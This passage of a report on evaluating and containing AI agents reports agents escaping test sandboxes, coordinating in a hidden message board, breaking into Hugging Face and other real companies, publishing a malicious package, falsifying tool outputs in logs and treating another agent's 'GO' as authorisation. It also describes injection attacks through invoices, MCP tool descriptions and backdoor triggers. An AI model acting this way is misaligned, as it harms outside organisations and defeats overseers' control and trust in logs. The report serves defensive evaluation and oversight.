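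Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With no false alarms in 13 models, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate is still about 21 percent. Even at a rate of 2 percent, a repository that scanned 10,000 clean models would have 200 false alarms to investigate.

The matched-model method's results varied widely between backdoors. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, it scored up to 0.91 for a backdoor in which a memorised suffix unlocked harmful answers, compared with 0.31 for a random order. It scored 0.78 against 0.18 for the Harry Potter backdoor, but only 0.40 against 0.17 for the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The researchers also included some topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. That assumption is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger that a careful attacker chose for its obscurity.

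In the blind audit, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. After another 80 hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The other team had deliberately given the honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few for statistical guarantees, so the score doesn't establish how good auditors are in general. It is still a reason not to accept an auditor's confidence without a record of past successes.

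In the audit, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at restoring hidden ability than at detecting sandbagging. A buyer can use the method only when they know which task to train on and what a correct answer looks like, which isn't the case with a secret trigger.

In *AuditBench*, the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, it succeeded in up to 87 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and an attacker can choose to train a model that way.

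Backdoors are hard to find partly because a buyer checking a new model usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew the triggers could separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly by looking inside the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who knew only what the backdoor would do, managed to work out the trigger for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently in ordinary use.

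### When the tested model changes

A buyer's own test result, like a certificate, may no longer hold after a change to the weights, adapters, prompt, tools or serving software, including compression done in good faith.

An adapter can add a backdoor to a model that had none, so a company that tests a base model thoroughly and then downloads somebody else's adapter has to test the two together. *TokenScanner* (2026) is a tool for finding such backdoors in adapters for image generators. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that people who merge or compress models, or configure the software around them, can also introduce backdoors, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

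A new system prompt can make a backdoor usable even if the prompt's author is honest. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when one trigger appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. A buyer could test for months with a system prompt that lacks the trigger phrase, then add it by accident in a routine edit.

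Some backdoor triggers are facts about the user. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's system prompt records each user's location and network address, and the researchers planted triggers such as the city of Reykjavik or a particular range of addresses. A company that had tested its agent in Berlin could set off such a backdoor by opening an office in Reykjavik, without changing the model.

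Moving a model from a chat window into an agent changes even more, because the agent's software adds tool descriptions, retrieved documents and memories of earlier work, any of which might contain a trigger. Matsuoka therefore argues that tests in a chat window can't certify the same model inside different software. A harmful instruction can also enter the agent's memory after approval and stay there until a later event activates it, without changing the model's weights or their hash.

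A buyer can't count on further training to remove a backdoor either. Training on clean data weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can be made to survive further training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights.

Retesting for ordinary mistakes is fairly easy. The council could run its 3,000 letters through the old and new versions, with random variation turned off, and compare each pair of answers. If all 3,000 pairs matched, it could be 95 percent confident that the update had changed the answers to no more than about 0.1 percent of similar letters. The error bound from the earlier test would then apply to the new version with a small increase. But the comparison would not detect a trigger that appears in none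 of those letters. An organisation's rules for when approvals expire need to account for this difference between ordinary mistakes and triggers.

### Which claims testing can support

Testing can confirm a backdoor much more easily than it can rule one out.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model fails on at most 0.1 percent of requests like these | 3,000 independent clean tests on real requests |
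| These particular attacks work at most 1 percent of the time | 300 independent failed attempts with those attacks |
| The new version does ordinary work like the old one | Matching answers from both versions on a large sample |
| The model has a backdoor | One trigger that other people can reproduce on the same files |
| The model has no backdoor | No test now available |

People who would relax controls as a model builds up a good record rely on evidence for the first claim. Suppose a benefits agency pays staff $4 to check each decision by hand, and a wrong decision costs $500 to correct. After 3,000 clean tests, ordinary mistakes should cost no more than about 50 cents per case on average, so checking every case would cost at least eight times what it saved. If money were the only consideration, checking every case forever would be hard to defend.

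The case for never relaxing containment still holds for sabotage, so the agency should keep its daily limit on how many records the model can change. A buyer should relax a control on the basis of behavioural evidence only if the tests cover the kind of failure the control is meant to stop.

A caseworker who checks for ordinary mistakes might also notice sabotage, and the agency would lose that protection if it stopped checking. The agency could keep much of that protection by checking a random 5 percent of cases. If a planted fault spoiled 60 decisions, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If it spoiled a single very large payment, the chance would be only 5 percent, so a person should check every large payment.

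A backdoor detector could change this if it did well in a convincing trial. Outsiders would have to plant many kinds of backdoor in models as large as the ones buyers use, try hard to evade the detector, and mix those models with clean ones. If the detector found all of 100 backdoored models and flagged none of 300 clean ones, the upper bounds on its error rates would be 3 percent for missed backdoors and 1 percent for false alarms. A buyer who thought a model had a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor could then lower that estimate to about 0.03 percent after a clean scan. That would be a good reason to relax some controls against the kinds of backdoor in the trial, at least until attackers adapted.

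The trial would be a much weaker reason to trust a hostile supplier, who could use a method it didn't include. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training with honestly chosen random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. It also works only if the buyer can specify the training method, and most buyers of language models choose a supplier because they can't specify one themselves.

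## Whether limits on tools can contain an untrusted model

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can still control what the model can access. For example, a daily limit on payments caps the daily loss from payments whether the model is backdoored, hijacked or mistaken.

Limiting a model's tools extends Kindervag's rule of least privilege from users to models. The limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them and whatever that software depends on.

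### One payment, from text to money

Suppose a town council lets a model pay suppliers up to $2,000 a day. It receives an invoice for $640 that contains a hidden instruction for any model reading it to pay $1,900 into a different account. The model follows the instruction, but so far it has only produced text, in a format that the surrounding software recognises as a request to use the payment tool.

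That software passes the request to the policy enforcement point, a gateway between the agent and the payment service. The gateway first establishes which agent sent the request and for which workload. The agent has its own account rather than the finance director's, so it doesn't inherit her access to payroll. The gateway then checks whether this agent may use the payment tool at all. The request passes both checks, because the agent is genuine and paying invoices is its job.

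The next check stops the theft. The gateway checks the arguments, which are the details the model has filled in, and refuses the payment because the account number doesn't match the council's register of suppliers. It doesn't need to detect the hidden text. An even safer gateway would have the model name only the supplier and the invoice, and would look up the account number itself.

A registered supplier could still send a bill for work it never did. That bill would pass the account check, so the gateway also checks for a purchase order and requires a clerk to approve anything above $500. The clerk's screen should show the supplier, amount and order from the council's own records, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring summary of a false bill. The approval should cover that exact payment and expire if any detail changes.

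The gateway then sends the payment to a service that holds the bank password, which the model never receives. The gateway also records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent can't edit.

None of this helps if the agent has another way to get at the money. An agent that can run commands on a machine where someone has stored the bank password can bypass the gateway and its checks. The council therefore has to work out everything the agent can reach, which may be much more than the tools in its configuration.

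Limits can also depend on who starts the agent. At the 2025 industry summit that Rahman and colleagues describe, panelists suggested letting only experienced developers use agents to change code, and having junior engineers use them for read-only tasks. This should reduce mistakes by people who can't yet recognise a bad change. But an experienced developer's agent could still read a poisoned file, so it needs its own limits.

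### Tools are purchases too

The council built its own payment tool, but many tools come from somebody else. Agents often connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as a search of the company's documents. When the agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each. The agent's software puts those descriptions into the model's input, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call.

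The server's publisher can therefore write text that the model reads before the user asks for anything. The description of a calendar tool might include an instruction to attach the user's latest emails to every request, while the user sees only the word "calendar".

A server can also change a tool's description later, and a publisher that runs the server on its own machines can change what the tool does without changing the description. Buyers of ordinary software met this problem in the changed-files attack, where a familiar version label came to point to malicious code. A buyer who runs the server in-house can pin the server's code to one version, record a hash of each description, and have the gateway refuse any tool whose description has changed until someone approves it. With a remote server, the buyer can check only the descriptions, so the server should get narrower permissions.

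Anyone can publish an MCP server. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) note in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* that MCP leaves other systems to authorise what an agent may do with a server. Some organisations at the 2025 summit block MCP connections by default or tightly limit them. Participants told Rahman and colleagues that tools which pull in code from internal repositories or documents "quietly expand the supply chain". Blocking by default seems right for a company that doesn't know which servers its developers have installed, since it can still admit a server after reviewing it.

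The same participants discussed reviewing each update by the new things it lets a package do, such as read files, start programs or use the network. This would suit MCP servers well, because a reviewer wouldn't have to read thousands of lines of code to understand that a calendar tool can now send email.

During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The package took the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes the scanner treated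 PyPI packages as safe to install. A scanner for suspicious software should not have had useful credentials within reach.

### Two designs for catching a bad tool or agent

A tool can pass every check when the buyer approves it and still go wrong later. Sharma and colleagues at the telecoms company Ericsson address this problem in phone networks, where one company's agent often uses another company's tool. At present, the tool's owner can discover a fault and restrict the tool internally while the other company's agent keeps using it. Sharma and colleagues propose a shared record that gives each tool a trust score out of 100 and one of six states.

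| State | How a tool gets there by default | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It is new | Work under closer monitoring for at least seven days |
| Trusted | It finishes the learning period with few anomalies | Everything in its scope |
| Monitored | Its score falls below 70 | The same, under closer monitoring |
| Restricted | Its score is below 50 after 24 hours in Monitored | Read only |
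| Revoked | Its score is below 20 after four hours in Restricted | Nothing |
| Deregistered | The operator confirms its removal | Nothing, permanently |

A tool loses points for straying from approved settings, reaching equipment outside its scope, worsening network performance, giving inconsistent recommendations, and other recent anomalies. In one example, an antenna-tuning tool drifts from its approved settings after a faulty update and loses 18 points. It loses ten more for worsening network performance and three for an anomaly, so its score falls to 69 and it becomes Monitored. Other companies' systems receive a notice. Tools that depend on the faulty one also lose points, with the penalty halving at each step for up to three steps. The operator can then trace the changes the tool made over the previous 72 hours and reverse the harmful ones.

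These rules suit a tool that deteriorates gradually better than one that turns hostile. By default, a Trusted tool takes at least 28 hours to reach Revoked, and it keeps all its powers for the first 24. At the simulation's average of two calls a minute, it could receive 2,880 calls in those 24 hours. Other companies can stop using it as soon as the notice arrives, and the operator can skip the delay by changing the policy, but a buyer facing a malicious tool needs a simple off switch. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that a tool might lose 15 points for reaching equipment outside its scope. That penalty alone would leave a tool with a perfect score still Trusted.

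The simulation was run 1,000 times, covering 72 hours each time, with 15 agents and 30 tools from three companies. Without any trust scheme, a fault affected 7.71 services on average before anyone contained it. The number fell to 3.82 when each company watched its own tools, and to 3.01 with the shared record, so most of the improvement didn't require sharing. These results depend largely on the assumptions that a notice would take about 55 milliseconds and that companies without a scheme would take three hours on average to detect a fault.

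In another set of runs, 31.7 percent of the dependent tools the scheme restricted had not degraded. The scheme also has no defence against a company that hides its own tool's faults or exaggerates a competitor's.

AEGIS, a system for supercomputers by Li and colleagues, monitors the agent instead of the tool. It starts with a profile of what the agent's task requires. The profile covers the data the agent may use, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, the time and memory it may use, and any sharing with other projects or agents. Software in the core of the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. If the agent violates the profile, AEGIS can slow its job, remove its access to files, suspend the job, or end the job and cancel the agent's credentials.

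The researchers tried four attacks, three times each: hiding instructions in shared data, planting them from another user's job on the same machine, compromising a tool, and having several agents cooperate to move data out. AEGIS caught all 12 attempts, typically after half a second. In a separate controlled test of the same attacks, a strict sandbox caught two of the four kinds, and software that analysed each agent separately caught none.

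AEGIS detects a violation after it has happened. In the trials, between 50 and 519 bytes typically got out before detection, and 50 bytes is enough for a password. An agent with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could send about six megabytes in half a second. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, but even if those were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7 percent. It works only if the profile is right and nobody has taken over the operating system or the cluster's scheduler.

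### When the test environment was not sealed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither company had meant those models to have internet access.

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes shared an internal service, used to install software packages, that could reach the internet. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on this service, and some gained internet access through it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests, but agents were soon exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. By 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI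 to investigate, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had assumed that agents without an internet connection of their own were isolated. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws in the shared service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed several chances to stop them. One internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that the board existed or what it meant.

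Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, although each was supposed to be working alone.

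The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident. A buyer who wants to contain an agent should therefore limit its time and computing as well as its tools, and give it an acceptable way to report that it can't do the job.

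One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it shouldn't damage outside infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Approval has to come through a channel that no agent can write to.

Logs need the same protection. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified outputs the investigators saw were obvious experiments, and the agents didn't manage to alter the original records behind the transcripts during the week under investigation. Still, the council should compare its agent's log with the bank's statement.

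Anthropic's failure was simpler. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which spanned six runs. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began.

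In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but didn't stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious package. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but three uncontrolled incidents can't establish that, and a buyer shouldn't rely on a model to notice a gap in its containment.

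A ban on foreign suppliers would not have prevented any of this, since both developers are American. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) similarly warns officials against sorting models into good and bad by country.

These incidents are not a fair test of the council's gateway. To measure what their models could do, both companies had asked them to attack computers and left out many of the safeguards customers get. OpenAI later found that its production system prompt and harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. It also believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgment after learning what to look for.

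The hundredfold reduction combines the effect of the system prompt, which changes what a model tries to do, with that of permissions, which change what it can do. A hijacked model may ignore the prompt, so a buyer can't count the prompt's share of the improvement as containment. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models didn't behave as intended) as a failure of security. That may well be true, but a sandbox is meant to contain a model when its alignment fails.

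### Harm that permissions don't stop

A model can do harm without tools if people act on what it writes. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 writes weaker code for a customer in Tibet. A sandbox can keep the model out of that customer's systems, but a programmer can still copy the code into them, where it runs with the programmer's authority. Participants at the 2025 summit worried that reliance on AI was weakening code review, and that some teams cared more about shipping quickly than about understanding their code. The buyer has to review and test the code, however tightly it has confined the model.

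People also tend to check requests less carefully when they have many to approve. If an agent sends a clerk 400 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, the clerk needs more than two hours a day to check them. If one request in a thousand is bad, the clerk will see one every two or three days and may stop checking carefully. Practitioners at the summit already felt overwhelmed by alerts about flaws in software components. Their experience is a good reason to ask for approval rarely, and only where a person can tell a good request from a bad one, although it isn't direct evidence about approving agents' actions.

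Some dangerous permissions can't be removed because the task requires them. A payroll agent has to be able to change people's pay. An agent that uses a hosted model has to send data to the model's supplier, and Li and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent can smuggle out other data in the same encrypted messages. Blocking that connection with a firewall would stop the agent from working. Running the model in-house closes this route, provided the machine can't reach the internet another way.

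OpenAI's package service was one such shared resource. Agents may also share file storage, a cache or a memory of earlier work, and they can pass messages through any place where one can write and another can read. Each agent may look harmless on its own. AEGIS caught the cooperating agents in its trial partly because it compared what different agents read and wrote.

Defenders of containment can accept all of this and still argue that limits reduce losses. Suppose attackers hijack the council's agent on five days in a year, and the account holds $80,000. The first hijacking could empty the account if there were no limit, but a bank-enforced limit of $2,000 a day would cap the total loss from all five at $10,000. This reply is strong as long as the attackers can't change the limit at the bank.

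The reply is weaker when one fault can remove several limits at once. If two barriers each fail in one attack out of 100, and fail independently, both will fail in one out of 10,000. If both rely on the same package service, the chance that both fail may be close to one in 100. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent a single compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. For the same reason, a limit at the bank protects the council better than a second one in its own gateway.

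### Measuring the protection

A buyer could test how much a set of permissions protects it by having a skilled person take the agent's place, with exactly the same access, and try to do as much damage as possible in a day. The result would be an amount of money or a number of records, and it wouldn't depend on how well the model usually behaves. If the person could steal only $2,000, the council would have good evidence that its limit works, but if they found the bank password, it would know that its gateway gave no real protection.

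Testing the real model would show how often such damage is likely to occur. Testers should run the same attacks with each control on and off, and let the attackers adapt to the controls. They should publish the underlying rates, because a hundredfold reduction is as hard to interpret on its own as CAISI's twelvefold difference in hijacking. They should also count the legitimate work each control blocks, because staff will look for ways around a gateway that keeps blocking ordinary invoices.

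The council can test its clerks by mixing harmless fake requests in with the real ones. If the clerks catch 90 of 100 fakes in the first month and 60 of 100 in the sixth, the council should send them fewer requests.

Before every run and after every network change, a tester inside the sandbox can check its isolation by trying to contact an outside machine they control. This would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection in minutes. It would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, because finding those required a capable attacker with plenty of time. A report that nobody escaped should therefore state who tried, for how long and with what computing budget.

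Outsiders have not yet published such a test of OpenAI's controls. The agreement for the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards and planned repairs were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents and whether a developer's fixes would address the causes. For now, buyers must rely on OpenAI's own account of whether its repairs work.

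## Which evidence should relax a control, and which should restore it

A buyer should relax a control only on evidence about the failure that control guards against. For example, if a model's files are quarantined in case someone has tampered with them, a valid signature can end the quarantine. It doesn't justify letting the model change a database, because a model can behave badly even when its files are genuine.

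This rule is easiest to break when the evidence is good. After a model has sorted 3,000 letters without a mistake, staff may feel that they can safely connect it to the internet, though its sorting accuracy has no bearing on what it could send out.

Genuine evidence can also describe a situation that no longer holds. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested under particular market conditions. In a severe market disruption, the test report is still accurate but no longer applies, even though the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's software would then lower the agent's limits, require a person's approval, or allow it only to recommend trades. A trial with a simulated broker shows that software can follow such rules, but not how much harm they prevent.

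### Six controls and the evidence for relaxing them

The periods in this table are illustrative, and a buyer with more at stake should shorten them.

| Control | Claim needed to relax it | Acceptable evidence | Who may produce it | How long it lasts | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File quarantine | These are the publisher's files, and they are safe to load | A verified signature, a permitted format, a clean scan and an uneventful trial load | The publisher signs; the buyer's security staff do the rest | While the files stay the same | A changed file, a stolen signing key, or a new flaw in the loading software |
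| Network isolation | The model can reach the addresses it needs and no others | A serious escape attempt that failed, by a tester with the model's access | Security staff or an outside tester | Three months | A network change, a new shared service, or an unexplained connection |
| Data limits | The extra data will stay where the buyer allows | A trace of where marked fake records end up, and an audit of any outside host | The buyer's privacy staff and an independent auditor | Six months | A new host, subcontractor, logging setting or type of data |
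| Read-only tools | Wrong changes would be rare, confined to the task and reversible | Correct drafts on real cases, a tested gateway and a rehearsed undo | Staff outside the project | Three months | A new model version, prompt or tool, or a failed undo |
| Human approval | Ordinary mistakes cost less than checking, and other limits contain sabotage | A long record of checked cases, with planted errors to test the checkers | Staff outside the project | Three months | A new version, a serious error, or a different mix of cases |
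| Spending or volume cap | The organisation could absorb and repair a larger loss | A rehearsed recovery and money set aside | The manager who would bear the loss | One budget year | A failed recovery or a smaller reserve |

The last row omits the model's track record because a cap limits the loss when that track record turns out to be misleading. A longer track record is therefore a poor reason to raise the cap. A manager could reasonably raise a cap from 50 records a day to 200 after staff have shown they can repair 200 in a day.

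A piece of evidence can be necessary for granting a permission but not sufficient. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for monitoring coding agents, would require a signed origin record before an agent could release software unattended. It would also require verified results, a log that others can replay, and automatic withdrawal of the permission if results get worse.

Low-stakes work doesn't need all of these checks. An agent that books meeting rooms, for example, doesn't need a quarterly escape test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and making permissions depend on current risk in settings such as hospitals.

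### The benefits agent in four stages

If the government agency has fixed the file handling that made its benefits agent fail Brandes's rule, it could give the agent more permissions in four stages. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Record needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated trial | Decide old cases with the names removed, on a machine with no network | No serious error in 300 cases; a skilled tester fails to get data out of the planned stage 2 system |
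| 2. Read-only use | Read one live case at a time and draft a decision | No serious error in 3,000 drafts; the gateway refuses 300 forbidden changes in a test copy; staff restore 100 altered test records |
| 3. Changes with approval | Enter a change that a caseworker has approved, up to 50 a day | No serious error in 3,000 changes, after a second check; caseworkers catch at least 95 of 100 planted errors |
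| 4. Capped changes without approval | Make small, reversible changes, up to 50 a day | To stay here, no serious error in five randomly chosen changes a day |

The agent needs only a modest accuracy record to leave stage 1. By the 3/n rule, 300 cases without an error put the upper bound on its error rate at 1 percent, which is tolerable while caseworkers still make every decision. Stage 2 adds the risk that live personal data could leak, so the escape test matters more than the accuracy score.

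In stage 2, the caseworkers should decide each case before they see the agent's draft. Otherwise the draft may influence them, and their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right. This makes stage 2 expensive, because the agency pays for both a full human decision and an AI draft on every case. At 50 cases a day, 3,000 cases take 60 working days.

By stage 3 the caseworkers may have stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose promoting an agent when people rarely correct it and somebody approves the promotion. They acknowledge that a low correction rate can come from a good agent or from a reviewer who no longer checks carefully, and recommend planting errors to tell the two apart.

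Weber and Taneja's formula requires the latest correction rate to be lower than the rate three periods earlier, so an agent that had never needed a correction could never be promoted. A fixed threshold avoids this. Weber and Taneja work for a start-up that develops such software, and their small trial measured the quality of an AI system's answers but did not test the promotion rule.

Some approvals should stay in stage 4. The agent can correct a postal address on its own, but a caseworker should still approve cancelling a payment, because the harm may be impossible to undo.

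No evidence now available justifies removing the daily cap, because no test can rule out a backdoor. The cap must also be enforced where the agent can't change it, in the records system or a gateway.

Managers may find a cap of 50 changes a day frustrating when the agent could make 3,000. They can raise the cap by improving the agency's ability to find and repair bad changes. They might also decide that stage 4 isn't worth the trouble. At $4 a check, approving 50 changes costs $200 a day, and stage 4 still requires five checks, which cost $20, so it saves only $180 a day.

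Many security officials would stop much earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep the benefits agent in stage 1. But in a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the guidance also concludes that organisations should deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, which seems to leave room for riskier tasks later.

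*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of autonomy and predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three, where people can still supervise and interrupt the agent. By that standard, an agency that never went past stage 3 would be normal.

### Whose evidence counts most

Evidence deserves more weight when its producer gains nothing from a good result, when it covers the same model version, prompt, tools and data the buyer will use, and when others can reproduce it. No common source of evidence does well on all three criteria.

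Supplier statements are the weakest evidence because the supplier wants the sale, usually describes the model in general terms, and may not give a method that others could repeat. But only the supplier knows some facts, such as what it trained the model on. For those, the buyer can at least require the statement in the contract, with a penalty if it is false.

A system card is better evidence. It is a supplier's report on a model and the tests the supplier ran before release, often with enough detail for others to run similar tests. But the supplier chose the tests and ran them without the buyer's prompt and tools.

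Third-party tests provide independent evidence as long as the supplier didn't choose the tester or control what it could publish. They are particularly useful for checking resistance to attacks, because few buyers employ people who can hijack an agent. Their main weakness is that they don't test the model in the buyer's own system.

Of the evidence available before deployment, a buyer's own trial comes closest to the real work, and the buyer can repeat it if staff keep the cases and settings. The trial is independent of the supplier, but the project team may badly want the model to pass, so the table of controls assigns the trial to people outside the project.

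Operating records come from the deployed system itself. They also help with the Australian Signals Directorate's concern that agents may behave differently under evaluation. But nobody can repeat the period the records cover, and a month without incidents shows little about attacks that nobody attempted.

To judge the risk of ordinary mistakes, a buyer should rely most on operating records and its own trials, then on third-party tests, system cards and supplier statements, in that order. To judge the risk of attacks, it should rely most on a good outside test of its own system, however long the system has run without incident.

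Adding up several weak pieces of evidence can mislead. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the same cause could have spoiled all of it. If a supplier, a consultant and a buyer all test a model on the same 200 public questions, their results are much closer to one test than to three.

### From a pile of evidence to a safety case

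Somebody has to explain why all this evidence together justifies the permission. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. It illustrates the method with a government system that helps evaluate tenders.

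A case for moving the benefits agent to stage 4 could start from this claim: over the next three months, staff will almost certainly notice a fault before the agent has made more than 50 wrong changes. The claim rests on three smaller ones:

- The agent makes at most 50 changes a day. Tests of the gateway support this.
- Staff check five of them, chosen at random after the agent has finished. The checking log supports this.
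- A caseworker who checks a wrong change recognises it 95 percent of the time. The planted errors support this.

Each wrong change has at least a one-in-ten chance of being checked, and so about a 9.5 percent chance of being caught. The chance that 50 wrong changes all go unnoticed is 0.905⁵⁰, or about 0.7 percent. This calculation does not assume that the model is honest, so it covers a backdoor as well as an ordinary fault, provided the caseworkers are as good at spotting real errors as planted ones.

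A good case also lists its defeaters, the facts that would undo a claim. If the agent could see which changes staff were about to check, it could behave well only on those five. If it could reach a second database account, it could get around the cap. Someone who opposes the project is often the best person to look for defeaters.

Readers should be suspicious of very small probabilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, including after any updates. By the 3/n rule, RobotCorp would need 30,000 harmless three-month periods, or 7,500 years, to support this from experience alone. It would instead have to argue from limits on what the agent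 can do.

Including future updates is also ambitious, since nobody can test a version that doesn't exist yet. But the RobotCorp case is meant to help managers decide whether to pay for the remaining controls and tests, not to show that the agent is ready to deploy.

Lee and colleagues cite updates as one of the main reasons safety cases are harder for AI. An aircraft maker can keep a certified design unchanged, but a company that builds on someone else's hosted model often can't. The safety case should therefore list the changes that would require new evidence.

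### What brings a control back

Relaxing a control should require a person's decision, but restoring one shouldn't have to wait for approval. Weber and Taneja would let only a person promote an agent but have software demote it automatically when its work gets worse. *Soei* does the same, for example when a model upgrade produces worse results.

A buyer can set some permissions to end automatically. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a digital certificate, valid for at most an hour, that lists the tools an agent may use and contains the hash of its model. If somebody replaces the model, the hash no longer matches and the permission ends, even if everyone has forgotten that the permission exists. With a hosted model, the buyer has no hash to check and depends largely on the supplier to disclose changes.

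When evidence lapses, the buyer should restore the controls that were relaxed because of it, and can leave the others alone. Shajari's software records which permissions depend on which evidence so that it can do this automatically. A small organisation could record the same information by adding one column to a spreadsheet.

When a model gets a new version or adapter, the agency could restore human approval for a few days while it compares the old and new versions on the 3,000 stored cases and repeats the attack tests. If the answers match and the attacks fail, the agent can return to stage 4. The cap stays in place throughout. Repeating stages 2 and 3 for every new version would take 120 working days, so if the supplier released one every three months, the agent would never get back to stage 4.

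**A new tool** changes what the agent can reach, so the escape test and the data trace lapse. It also adds text to the model's input, so the agency should rerun a sample of ordinary cases.

Human approval should return when the work changes, even if the agent stays the same. If Parliament changed the benefit rules in April, for example, the agent's 3,000 correct decisions would all have been made under the old rules. A person should approve its decisions until it has a record under the new ones.

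After an incident, the agency should first stop the agent and then work out which claim failed. If a hidden instruction made the agent alter the wrong person's record, the gateway let through a change outside the task, so the agency should return the agent to read-only access until somebody has repaired and retested the gateway. The agency should ask the same questions after a serious incident at another buyer of the same model.

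When a model's supplier changes owners, the weights that the buyer has already downloaded stay the same, and their test results remain as good as before. But the new owner controls future versions, the signing key and any hosted service, so the buyer should resume quarantining new files until it has confirmed the new owner's key, and restore the data limits on a hosted model until it knows who can read the data.

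Actions that have been approved but not yet carried out also need attention. In another of Shajari's examples, the software approves and queues a trade, but the agent's trading limit falls before the trade goes through. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still make the trade. Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority, so a change in the limit might raise the number from 41 to 42. The last checkpoint before the market then refuses any order marked 41. Without this check, forty benefit changes approved on Friday evening could similarly do damage on Monday.

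### When the test itself was wrong

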